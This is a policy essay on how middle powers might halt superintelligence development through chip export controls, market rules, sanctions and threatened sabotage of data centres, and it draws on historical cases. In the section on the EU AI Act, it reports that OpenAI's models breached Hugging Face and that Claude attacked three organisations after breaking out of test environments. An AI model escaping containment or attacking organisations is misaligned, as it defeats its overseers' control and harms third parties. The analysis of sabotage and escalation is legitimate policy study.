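The United States has received most of the world's new AI chips, so it would lose the most if the supply stopped. China gets a smaller share from abroad and already makes some of its own. A coalition that stopped Taiwanese and South Korean sales to everyone could therefore slow AI development in the United States while China's continued, and an American government would see that as taking China's side.

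*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a similar argument about an invasion of Taiwan. A war would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry and deprive everyone of its output, but Chinese factories would be disrupted less unless somebody bombed them.

The size of the problem depends on how fast China can expand its own production. Suppose China now has 5 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which would be at most about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. The next table compares two scenarios, one in which China keeps producing 0.9 million a year and one in which its output doubles every year. In both, China buys no chips abroad and loses 10% of its stock a year.

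| Years after the cut-off | United States | China, constant output | China, output doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 1 | 32 million | 5.4 million | 6.3 million |
| 2 | 29 million | 5.8 million | 9.3 million |
| 3 | 26 million | 6.1 million | 16 million |
| 4 | 24 million | 6.4 million | 28 million |

If China's output stays flat, the United States still has almost four times as much computing power as China after four years. If it doubles each year, China overtakes the United States in the fourth year.

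Experts disagree about how much existing export controls limit China's production of AI chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a package) in 2026. It warns that without tighter controls Huawei will be able to challenge the American lead. IFP, an American think tank, says existing controls on chip-making equipment prevent Huawei from producing AI chips at scale. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese die has much less computing power than one of Nvidia's newest, and dies are of little use without memory.

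Memory may be China's greatest weakness. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Part of that fall would come from Nvidia's growth, but the estimate suggests yearly doubling would be very difficult under a South Korean embargo. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, but that figure covers the whole economy, so it is better evidence of how much a shortage would hurt than of who would lead in AI.

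The objection is therefore strong if the coalition only stops exports of finished chips, but weaker if it also stops exports of memory, materials, parts and servicing for Chinese factories. Even the broader controls would not fully constrain Chinese chip-making in the first few years. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory-makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

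### Could controls treat both superpowers equally?

The same restrictions would affect the United States and China unequally. A ban on EUV sales would change nothing for China, which has never received an EUV machine. A ban on finished AI chips would harm the United States far more than China. Members could set different restrictions for each country to equalise the effects, but they would then have to defend rules that look biased to both sides.

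A quota on chip sales to the United States could solve part of the problem. The United States now has about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China. If China kept making 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year, the coalition could keep that ratio constant by selling the United States about 6.5 million a year, a quarter of what it probably received in 2026. Both countries' stocks would grow much more slowly than today. If China's factories deteriorated for lack of servicing, the coalition could reduce its sales to the United States to match.

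The quota would be hard to administer because it would depend on estimates of Chinese output, which are disputed, and on how much smuggling members failed to stop. The United States might also disagree that its current lead is the right one to preserve. But a quota would answer the complaint that the coalition was helping China win, and would leave the United States with something to lose if it retaliated.

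Members would also have to work outside the existing international export-control system, because the main agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and the United States is one of its 42 members. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, warns that controls that target particular states or serve purely strategic interests undermine the legitimacy of such systems. A coalition could answer that criticism better than the United States has if it applied published limits to both superpowers and offered both a way to have sales restored.

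### What American controls on China achieved

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that it acted alone after consulting its allies, and gambled that they would follow. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023. This is encouraging for a coalition that wants to start with a few members, although the Netherlands and Japan were following a superpower that could pressure them.

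The United States announced its controls in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to buy chips. The first rules still allowed weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. According to Epoch AI, these made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal. CSIS (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained one model on chips it had stockpiled before October 2022, and the more impressive DeepSeek-R1 on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

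Enforcement also failed at the factory, where TSMC made large numbers of processor dies that reached Huawei through another company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames this on a lack of basic due diligence. Other chips passed through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

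Even leaky controls seem to have held China back. Its companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, up from 244,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Weekly*. This is nearly a fivefold increase, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's total tripled in 2025 alone. Chinese companies' models nevertheless stayed only months behind, so China's disadvantage in capability has been smaller than its large disadvantage in chips. A coalition should expect the same if it restricts the United States.

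The controls also gave Chinese firms a protected market. Huawei has led the way in reducing China's dependence on foreign AI chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Weekly*. ASML's finance chief argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He has an obvious commercial interest, and China was trying to replace foreign suppliers before 2022. But export controls turn a government's wish for self-sufficiency into guaranteed orders for domestic firms, and they would do the same in the United States.

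American policy has since become less consistent. In 2025 the government required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, and then reversed the decision. In 2026 it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. IFP says Nvidia made 250,000 of them for China before moving production capacity to newer chips for American customers. Because the factories are full, IFP argues, each H200 sent to China deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains. More recently the Commerce Department closed a loophole that let restricted countries use AI chips in foreign data centres, though exemptions remain.

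### What China's rare-earth controls achieved

China showed in 2025 that a chokepoint can change American policy quickly. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. In April it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks carmakers on three continents were short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago.

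By early July the United States had withdrawn recent restrictions on chip-design software for China as part of a deal to restore supplies. It reversed its decision on the H20 later that month, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets.

In October China announced much broader rules, including its own version of the foreign direct product rule for goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Donald Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States halved a 20% tariff and, also for a year, suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

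China's controls worked partly because manufacturers held small stocks of magnets, so shortages appeared within weeks. American data centres, by contrast, would keep running after deliveries of AI chips stopped, though investors who had counted on rapid growth might panic long before a shortage was felt. China also asked for concessions that an American president could grant quickly and later reverse. Agreeing to give up ASI would be far harder, and a temporary suspension would not be enough.

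China could also withstand American retaliation better than most middle powers could. A dispute with China showed that the Netherlands is vulnerable to retaliation. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged cheap chips that European carmakers needed. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

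Chokepoints also weaken with use, because the target looks for other sources of supply. In July 2025 the American defence department took a stake in MP Materials, a domestic rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on photoresists and two other materials for South Korea's chip industry. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to grant licences, and their owners looked for other suppliers and made more of the materials at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

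## Could sanctions and market access persuade a superpower to stop?

A chip embargo would take years to do much harm to a superpower that already has millions of chips. A coalition could also close its markets to AI companies that refused limits on development, or impose sanctions on the superpower as a whole.

### What foreign customers are worth

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report on the company's stock-market filing (东方财富网, 2026, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*). Total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion (龙, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*), so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion. Revenue then grew to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed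 and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The table assumes that both companies now earn a third of their revenue abroad. That share may be too low for OpenAI, since people all over the world use ChatGPT.

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Annual rate | A third of the annual rate |
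|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $68 billion | $23 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $40 billion | $13 billion |

A coalition could withhold less than the full $36 billion, because some of these customers live in countries that would not join. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, although about 16 cents of each dollar goes to the platforms. OpenAI has complained that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions.

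Losing a third of their revenue would seriously hurt both companies. Dina reports that OpenAI is far from profitable, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic also owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, so this revenue could disappear quickly.

The loss would matter much less to the American government, because $36 billion is only about 0.1% of the country's GDP. The government showed that it would give up some of this income for control when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access in June 2026.

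Google has far more to lose abroad. Its parent, Alphabet, had $350 billion in revenue in 2024, about half of it from outside the United States and $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If a coalition made market access for Google's search and advertising business conditional on the company's AI research, it would have much more leverage than if it restricted only AI services. But blocking Google would deprive the coalition's own citizens of products they use every day.

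Market access gives a coalition less influence over China. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and a European firm that runs a free copy on its own computers pays the developer nothing. The coalition could ban such copies, but the developer would lose little income.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU already requires AI developers to follow its rules if they want access to its market. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not limit how large a model they may train.

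Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum in 2026 is about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the maximum in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion, or eight days' revenue at the current rate. The power to withdraw a model is therefore a much greater threat than the fines.

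In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the law. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products would move even later. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for preventing ASI, kept their original date.

The first big test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The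 Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the breaches happened. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

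That dispute matters for prevention because a company could build ASI without selling it in Europe. Companies do automated AI research internally, with models that customers may not see for months. A rule could restrict that work if it covered the conduct of any company that sells in Europe, but not if it covered only the products on sale.

### Would market rules change what companies build?

Supporters of such rules rely on the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because it is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. The effect should be strong for AI, since training a second frontier model would be very expensive. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that a vital market can in practice regulate development by setting conditions for entry. But he thinks that if a rule became a burden, developers would quickly get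 the American government to help them avoid it. He argues that this kind of regulation works best when politicians are paying little attention, as with the EU's privacy law, and that AI is now too prominent to escape their attention.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly support him. In June, Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American technology firms (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. The next day, Trump announced an investigation of European trade practices, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

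However, the threat in June did not prevent the fine in July, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The EU seems willing to defy Washington over modest penalties such as Google's fine, which was about 0.3% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Nobody knows whether it would withdraw a leading American model from sale and accept the tariffs that would probably follow.

Restricting market access has won smaller concessions from AI companies. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Those changes required little of OpenAI. Meta responded differently to EU regulation in 2024, withholding an AI model from the EU because it said the rules were unpredictable.

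A company that had to choose between European customers and its most advanced research would probably leave Europe, at least if it thought ASI was close. Market rules could still get companies to accept safety tests, incident reporting and perhaps inspections, which would help with verification. The rules are unlikely to stop development unless a coalition makes much more of a company's business depend on following them.

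### How the sanctions would escalate

After tighter export controls, the agreement's next penalty would be targeted sanctions. These might freeze a company's assets, ban its executives from travelling to member countries and forbid investors in those countries to fund it. The investment ban could matter most to companies that lose money. SoftBank of Japan has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. American investors could replace them, though perhaps on worse terms.

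A broad embargo would follow. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India bought about half of America's goods exports in 2024, worth about $1 trillion, or 3.5% of its GDP. They bought nearly a third of China's, worth about 6% of its GDP. The economic loss would be smaller than these figures because exporters would find some other buyers. But the superpower would also lose imports that its factories need.

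Sanctions would also hurt the coalition members that impose them. Canada sells about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it would probably want its partners to cover part of its losses.

The most severe sanction would be complete economic isolation. *The US Gains from Trade* (2018), by Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, reviews estimates of what the United States would lose if it could not import anything. The estimates range from 2% to 8% of GDP a year, or about $0.6–2.5 trillion today. Losses would be larger in the first years because firms need time to replace foreign suppliers. But no coalition could isolate the United States completely if China and many smaller countries kept trading with it.

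### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known record of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They gave each case two scores, each from 1 to 4, for how far the target did what the sender wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the 2007 edition, 70 of 204 cases (34%) succeeded. The rate was 51% when the sender wanted a modest policy change, but only about 30% when it wanted a major one or tried to weaken the target's military.

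In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape examined the 40 cases counted as successes, out of 115, in an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. He accepted only five, which would cut the success rate to about 4%. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others and that in eight the target had never made the concession. Six were trade disputes or otherwise fell outside his definition of sanctions, and the evidence on three was unclear.

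Much of this disagreement is about what sanctions are for. Pape asked whether they could replace force, while Hufbauer and colleagues gave them credit for contributing to a result. The coalition agreement combines sanctions with a right to use force, so Hufbauer and colleagues' higher count is relevant to the plan as a whole, and Pape's is a better guide to what sanctions could do alone. Both counts may underestimate sanctions, because when a threat works the sender never has to carry it out, and many such cases go unrecorded.

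Neither percentage is a good estimate of the coalition's chances, because most targets were far smaller than the countries imposing the sanctions. A coalition of the rich democracies and India would have an economy only about 1.3 times as large as America's.

Connolly (2023) argues in *Between War and Words* that a broad and unified coalition is the most important condition for success. In 1914 Britain dominated the world's shipping, finance and trade insurance, yet its economic campaign against Germany caused so much disruption that the cabinet soon retreated from a total blockade. Connolly writes that another two years passed before a functioning alliance could exhaust Germany and its partners. Hufbauer and colleagues, however, found that adding countries does not reliably make sanctions succeed, partly because governments seek many partners when their aim is difficult.

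The League of Nations tried something close to a coalition of middle powers against a strong state. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about 50 members restricted trade with it. They left out oil, partly because they feared war and partly because the United States, a major producer outside the League, might have kept supplying it. Italy conquered Ethiopia within eight months. The League's founding treaty obliged members to help one another bear the costs of sanctions. Connolly shows that a more ambitious plan to guarantee loans for countries under attack never took effect.

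Sanctions on Russia are a more recent reason for caution. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments and banned exports of advanced chips. The International Monetary Fund predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by a little over 1%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by heavy military spending. China and India bought Russian oil, and traders in third countries supplied restricted chips.

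The sanctions made the war more expensive, and Connolly says they weakened Russia's ability to fight it. But the threat of them did not prevent the invasion, and Russia was still fighting more than three years later. Russia has about 2% of the world's GDP, and the countries sanctioning it included the United States. A coalition against ASI would face a target with about a quarter of the world's GDP and would not control the dollar.

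Iran is a more encouraging case, and a closer parallel because the sanctions aimed to limit a strategic technology. The United Nations first imposed them in 2006, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. In 2015 Iran agreed to inspections and cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. Reaching that deal took almost nine years of sanctions against a small economy, with both superpowers supporting the United Nations measures. The deal began to collapse after the United States withdrew in 2018.

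### Trade clauses in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Treaties can also use trade to persuade countries to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and banned some of their products that contained CFCs. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt.

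This gave exporters a reason to join. South Korea, which sold refrigerators and cars abroad, would have lost customers if it had stayed out. It joined in 1992. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, partly because of the trade clauses and partly because a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

The coalition agreement would restrict trade even with harmless countries that declined to join. The coalition could improve it by adopting the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that obey the limits. Indonesia, for example, might accept inspections but not promise to embargo the United States. The protocol's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and gave up because customs officers could not identify such goods. A coalition would have the same trouble identifying American goods that AI had helped to design.

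The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. Members may trade chemicals on the first list only with each other, and since 2000 the same has applied to the second. Buyers outside the treaty must certify how they will use chemicals on the third. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

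In that case trade rules helped persuade a superpower, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The United States had helped write the treaty and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. The companies that feared exclusion made ordinary chemicals and did not want to sell the banned weapons. With ASI, the companies that would lose most from exclusion are often the ones trying to build it. A coalition would have to rely on other exporters, such as farmers and aircraft makers, to lobby for restraint.

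The Montreal Protocol had similar advantages. It could take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, and the largest producers, the United States and the European Community, were among the first members. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell. A coalition against ASI would begin with at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and would ask superpowers to give up something that has no substitute. North Korea and Egypt have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its trade clauses, which suggests that such clauses have little effect on a government that thinks it has strong security reasons to stay out.

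### If a government expects superintelligence soon

A superpower that expected ASI in three years would have to endure sanctions for only that long. At 2–8% of GDP a year, complete isolation would cost the United States 6–24% of one year's GDP over three years. In 1944 alone, it spent well over a third of its GDP on the Second World War. A government that hoped for permanent military dominance, or feared that its rival would get it, could easily decide to accept that loss. If it expected to wait ten years, the total would be 20–80% of one year's GDP, and voters might have two or three chances to remove the government.

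This objection assumes that the government is confident about ASI and can ignore economic harm at home, but either assumption may not be true. In April 2025, a week after announcing new tariffs, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days when investors began selling American government bonds. A president who only half believed the forecasts about ASI might respond similarly to a financial crisis. The objection is much stronger if the leader sees ASI as a matter of national survival.

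Amadori and colleagues reply that even if sanctions could not stop such a government, they could slow its AI programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

A rough calculation suggests that restricting AI services would gain very little time. Suppose American AI companies lost the whole $36 billion of foreign revenue, and the country's spending on data centres fell by the same amount. That would be about 5% of the $700 billion or more that the five biggest spenders plan for this year. If additions to computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a 5% cut sets the programme back by

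ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.06 years,

or about three weeks. If broader sanctions caused a panic that halved investment, the delay would be about nine months. The government could shorten either delay by paying for the data centres itself.

Nine months might be enough for governments to agree on how to use forces they already have, but not to build new ones. Sanctions might also shorten the time available. In 1941 the United States and its partners cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's stocks would last two years at most, and its leaders chose to attack before the oil ran out. A superpower under embargo might similarly put its AI programme under military control and take more risks to finish it sooner.

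The economic measures would therefore be most likely to work if members used them while leaders in Washington and Beijing still thought ASI was distant or doubtful. But the evidence most likely to persuade 30 parliaments to accept a trade war, such as an AI system that could clearly do the work of AI researchers, would also persuade a superpower that ASI was near. Members could reduce this problem by passing sanctions laws in advance, to take effect when a state crossed a red line, but they would have to do so before most of their voters saw any need.

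## Would the threat of sabotage or force deter a superpower, or start a war?

If a government expected ASI within a few years and was willing to endure an embargo, the coalition could threaten it only with force. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes allowing, but not requiring, members to use force against the most dangerous AI research, which it would treat as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack". A superpower would therefore want to know which members, if any, would attack.

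### Does research count as an armed attack?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Under Article 51, a state may still use force in self-defence, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. The Council can also authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto that.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can lawfully use force in self-defence. Those who think it can act earlier usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels in 1837. British forces crossed into New York State, set the ship on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment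 for deliberation", and that its use of force was proportionate.

Force against AI research would be hard to justify under that test. Years of escalating sanctions would help members show that they had tried other means, but would hardly help them show that they had no time to deliberate.

Some governments interpret imminence more loosely. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors that includes how likely and how severe an attack would be, and whether there would be a later chance to prevent it. Lawyers had developed the list mainly for attacks by armed groups, but it suits the coalition's argument, because nobody could resist a state that already had a decisive strategic advantage. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose roughly 120 members include India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, has opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51. The coalition would need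 some of those countries to reach its population threshold. Members do not always follow a strict reading in practice. India, for example, called its 2019 air strike on Pakistan pre-emptive.

Even on the looser reading, somebody must be planning an attack. A company training a model may only want to sell it, and if the company lost control of the model, the harm would be an accident. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear plants. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, many governments called the attack illegal, while the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. But in both cases Israel said it feared a weapon in the hands of a declared enemy, and Canada could not describe the United States that way.

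The legal doctrine of necessity fits accidents better. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker in international waters, to limit an oil spill, and no state protested. But necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, so it would do little to excuse bombing a data centre in Texas.

| Step in the legal argument | How well established it is |
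|---|---|
| A state may use force against an armed attack, and others may help if it asks | Settled |
| The force must be necessary and proportionate | Settled |
| A state may strike first if an attack is imminent | Many states accept this and many reject it |
| A distant attack counts as imminent if this is the last chance to stop it | A few states accept this, including Britain and the United States |
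| AI research can be equivalent to an armed attack | New |
| Members can create a right to use force against an outsider by agreeing on it | Contrary to the Charter, which overrides other treaties |

Scher and colleagues would also allow attacks as a last resort. *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, sets out possible conditions. A state would need credible evidence and, except in an emergency, would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to announce publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. These conditions would make an attack easier to defend politically. Other parties to the treaty would promise not to retaliate, but a superpower outside it would not have made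 that promise.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats of sabotage could restrain the superpowers without a treaty. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

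They argue that a rival's ASI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so a state that saw ASI coming would rather disable the project than wait. They think this would be fairly easy, because above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. Each superpower would then expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so would hold back. They think this already describes relations between the United States and China.

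A state would respond in escalating steps, beginning with espionage, then moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities that might threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To prevent misunderstandings, they want each side to make its own steps for escalation known, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for a rival to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

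Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70%);
- China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%);
- the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

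Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a description of what will happen.

MAIM is a theory about great powers, and much of it does not apply to the coalition. Middle powers have no ASI project to lose, so the vulnerability would not be mutual, and a superpower would retaliate against something else, such as their trade or security. Most of them also have nothing to match a superpower's nuclear weapons if the conflict escalated that far. If both of Delaney's 60% figures were only 30% for a middle power, the overall chance would fall from 25% to about 6%.

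Having no ASI project gives middle powers one advantage. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China also restrained its own AI, because otherwise China would seem to be sabotaging a competitor. Coalition members would already have accepted limits on themselves, but they would still have to show that they were pressing China equally hard.

### Could middle powers tell when to act?

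Delaney expects China to monitor American AI closely, because China has good spies and the American companies' security is probably inadequate. Middle powers can find large data centres by satellite but would often not know what was running inside. Britain, Canada and Australia have capable intelligence services, but they work so closely with American agencies that they would risk losing much of their own information if they spied on the United States. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government.

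*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a threat of sabotage may not work unless states make early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. A coalition could make such a ban one of its first red lines, since members could check compliance long before anyone was close to ASI.

Defining when research becomes dangerous enough to justify force would be harder. Delaney warns that a superpower could advance in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, grew with no obvious moment for a foreign government to intervene.

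Delaney also replies to this objection. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. But NATO has powerful forces and decades of practice in using them together. A new coalition would have neither, so it would depend more on written red lines, and if a superpower crossed one without consequences, the rest would lose much of their value.

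### Attacks on data centres in recent wars

Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. During the war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026, Iran tried to cause economic damage by attacking its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist sites. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN story, reports that this strategy also showed that AI data centres were vulnerable. Antipov (2026), in *Облачные провайдеры стали военной целью*, reports that satellites photographed new damage to data centres in Bahrain that summer.

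Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made hosting and investing in data centres a test of loyalty, then also used the data centres for military purposes. A middle power that hosts American AI may therefore become a target in a superpower's war.

The clearest case is Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Ukrainian drones struck its data centre at Sasovo on the night of 7 October 2026, another in the Kaluga region on 9 October, and a third in Vladimir that weekend. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these were three of the company's six data centres in Russia, and that two shut down completely. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres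 in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) confirms the attacks and lists two more targets, a data centre belonging to Sber and a VKontakte server farm. It cites experts who think repairs could take months or years.

Yandex moved work to its other sites after the first strike, but payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* also reports disruption in other countries where Yandex operates.

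Neither side seems to have deterred the other. Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres first and, according to Meduza (*Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026), joked about the results. *'We always respond in kind'* (Hyatt, 2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that Russia was still attacking them. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes Ukraine's aims as retaliation and economic damage. Ukraine was not trying to stop Russia from developing AI.

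These attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable but much weaker evidence about escalation. Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years, so striking a data centre could not start a war between them. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. During a war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Attackers must also weigh the harm to civilians, which may be considerable if the same building serves hospitals and banks. A coalition that struck first in peacetime would have to satisfy those rules and also justify starting the war.

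### How much would an attack delay?

The United States is a much bigger target than Yandex. On the earlier estimates, it has about 36 million H100-equivalents and could have 97 million a year from now, 2.7 times as many. To set that growth back by six months, which is Delaney's standard for success, an attack would have to destroy a fraction

1 − 1 ÷ √2.7 ≈ 39%

of the existing stock. That is 14 million H100-equivalents, as many as in nine data centres the size of today's largest. Destroying the largest one alone would remove about 4% of the stock and delay growth by roughly two weeks.

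An attack on the sites where a leading company trains its AI might disrupt its work for longer than this suggests, but the US government could give it other companies' chips. A coalition would gain more time if it also stopped selling chips and chip-making equipment, because the United States could not easily replace its losses. Sabotage and export controls would therefore work much better together than separately.

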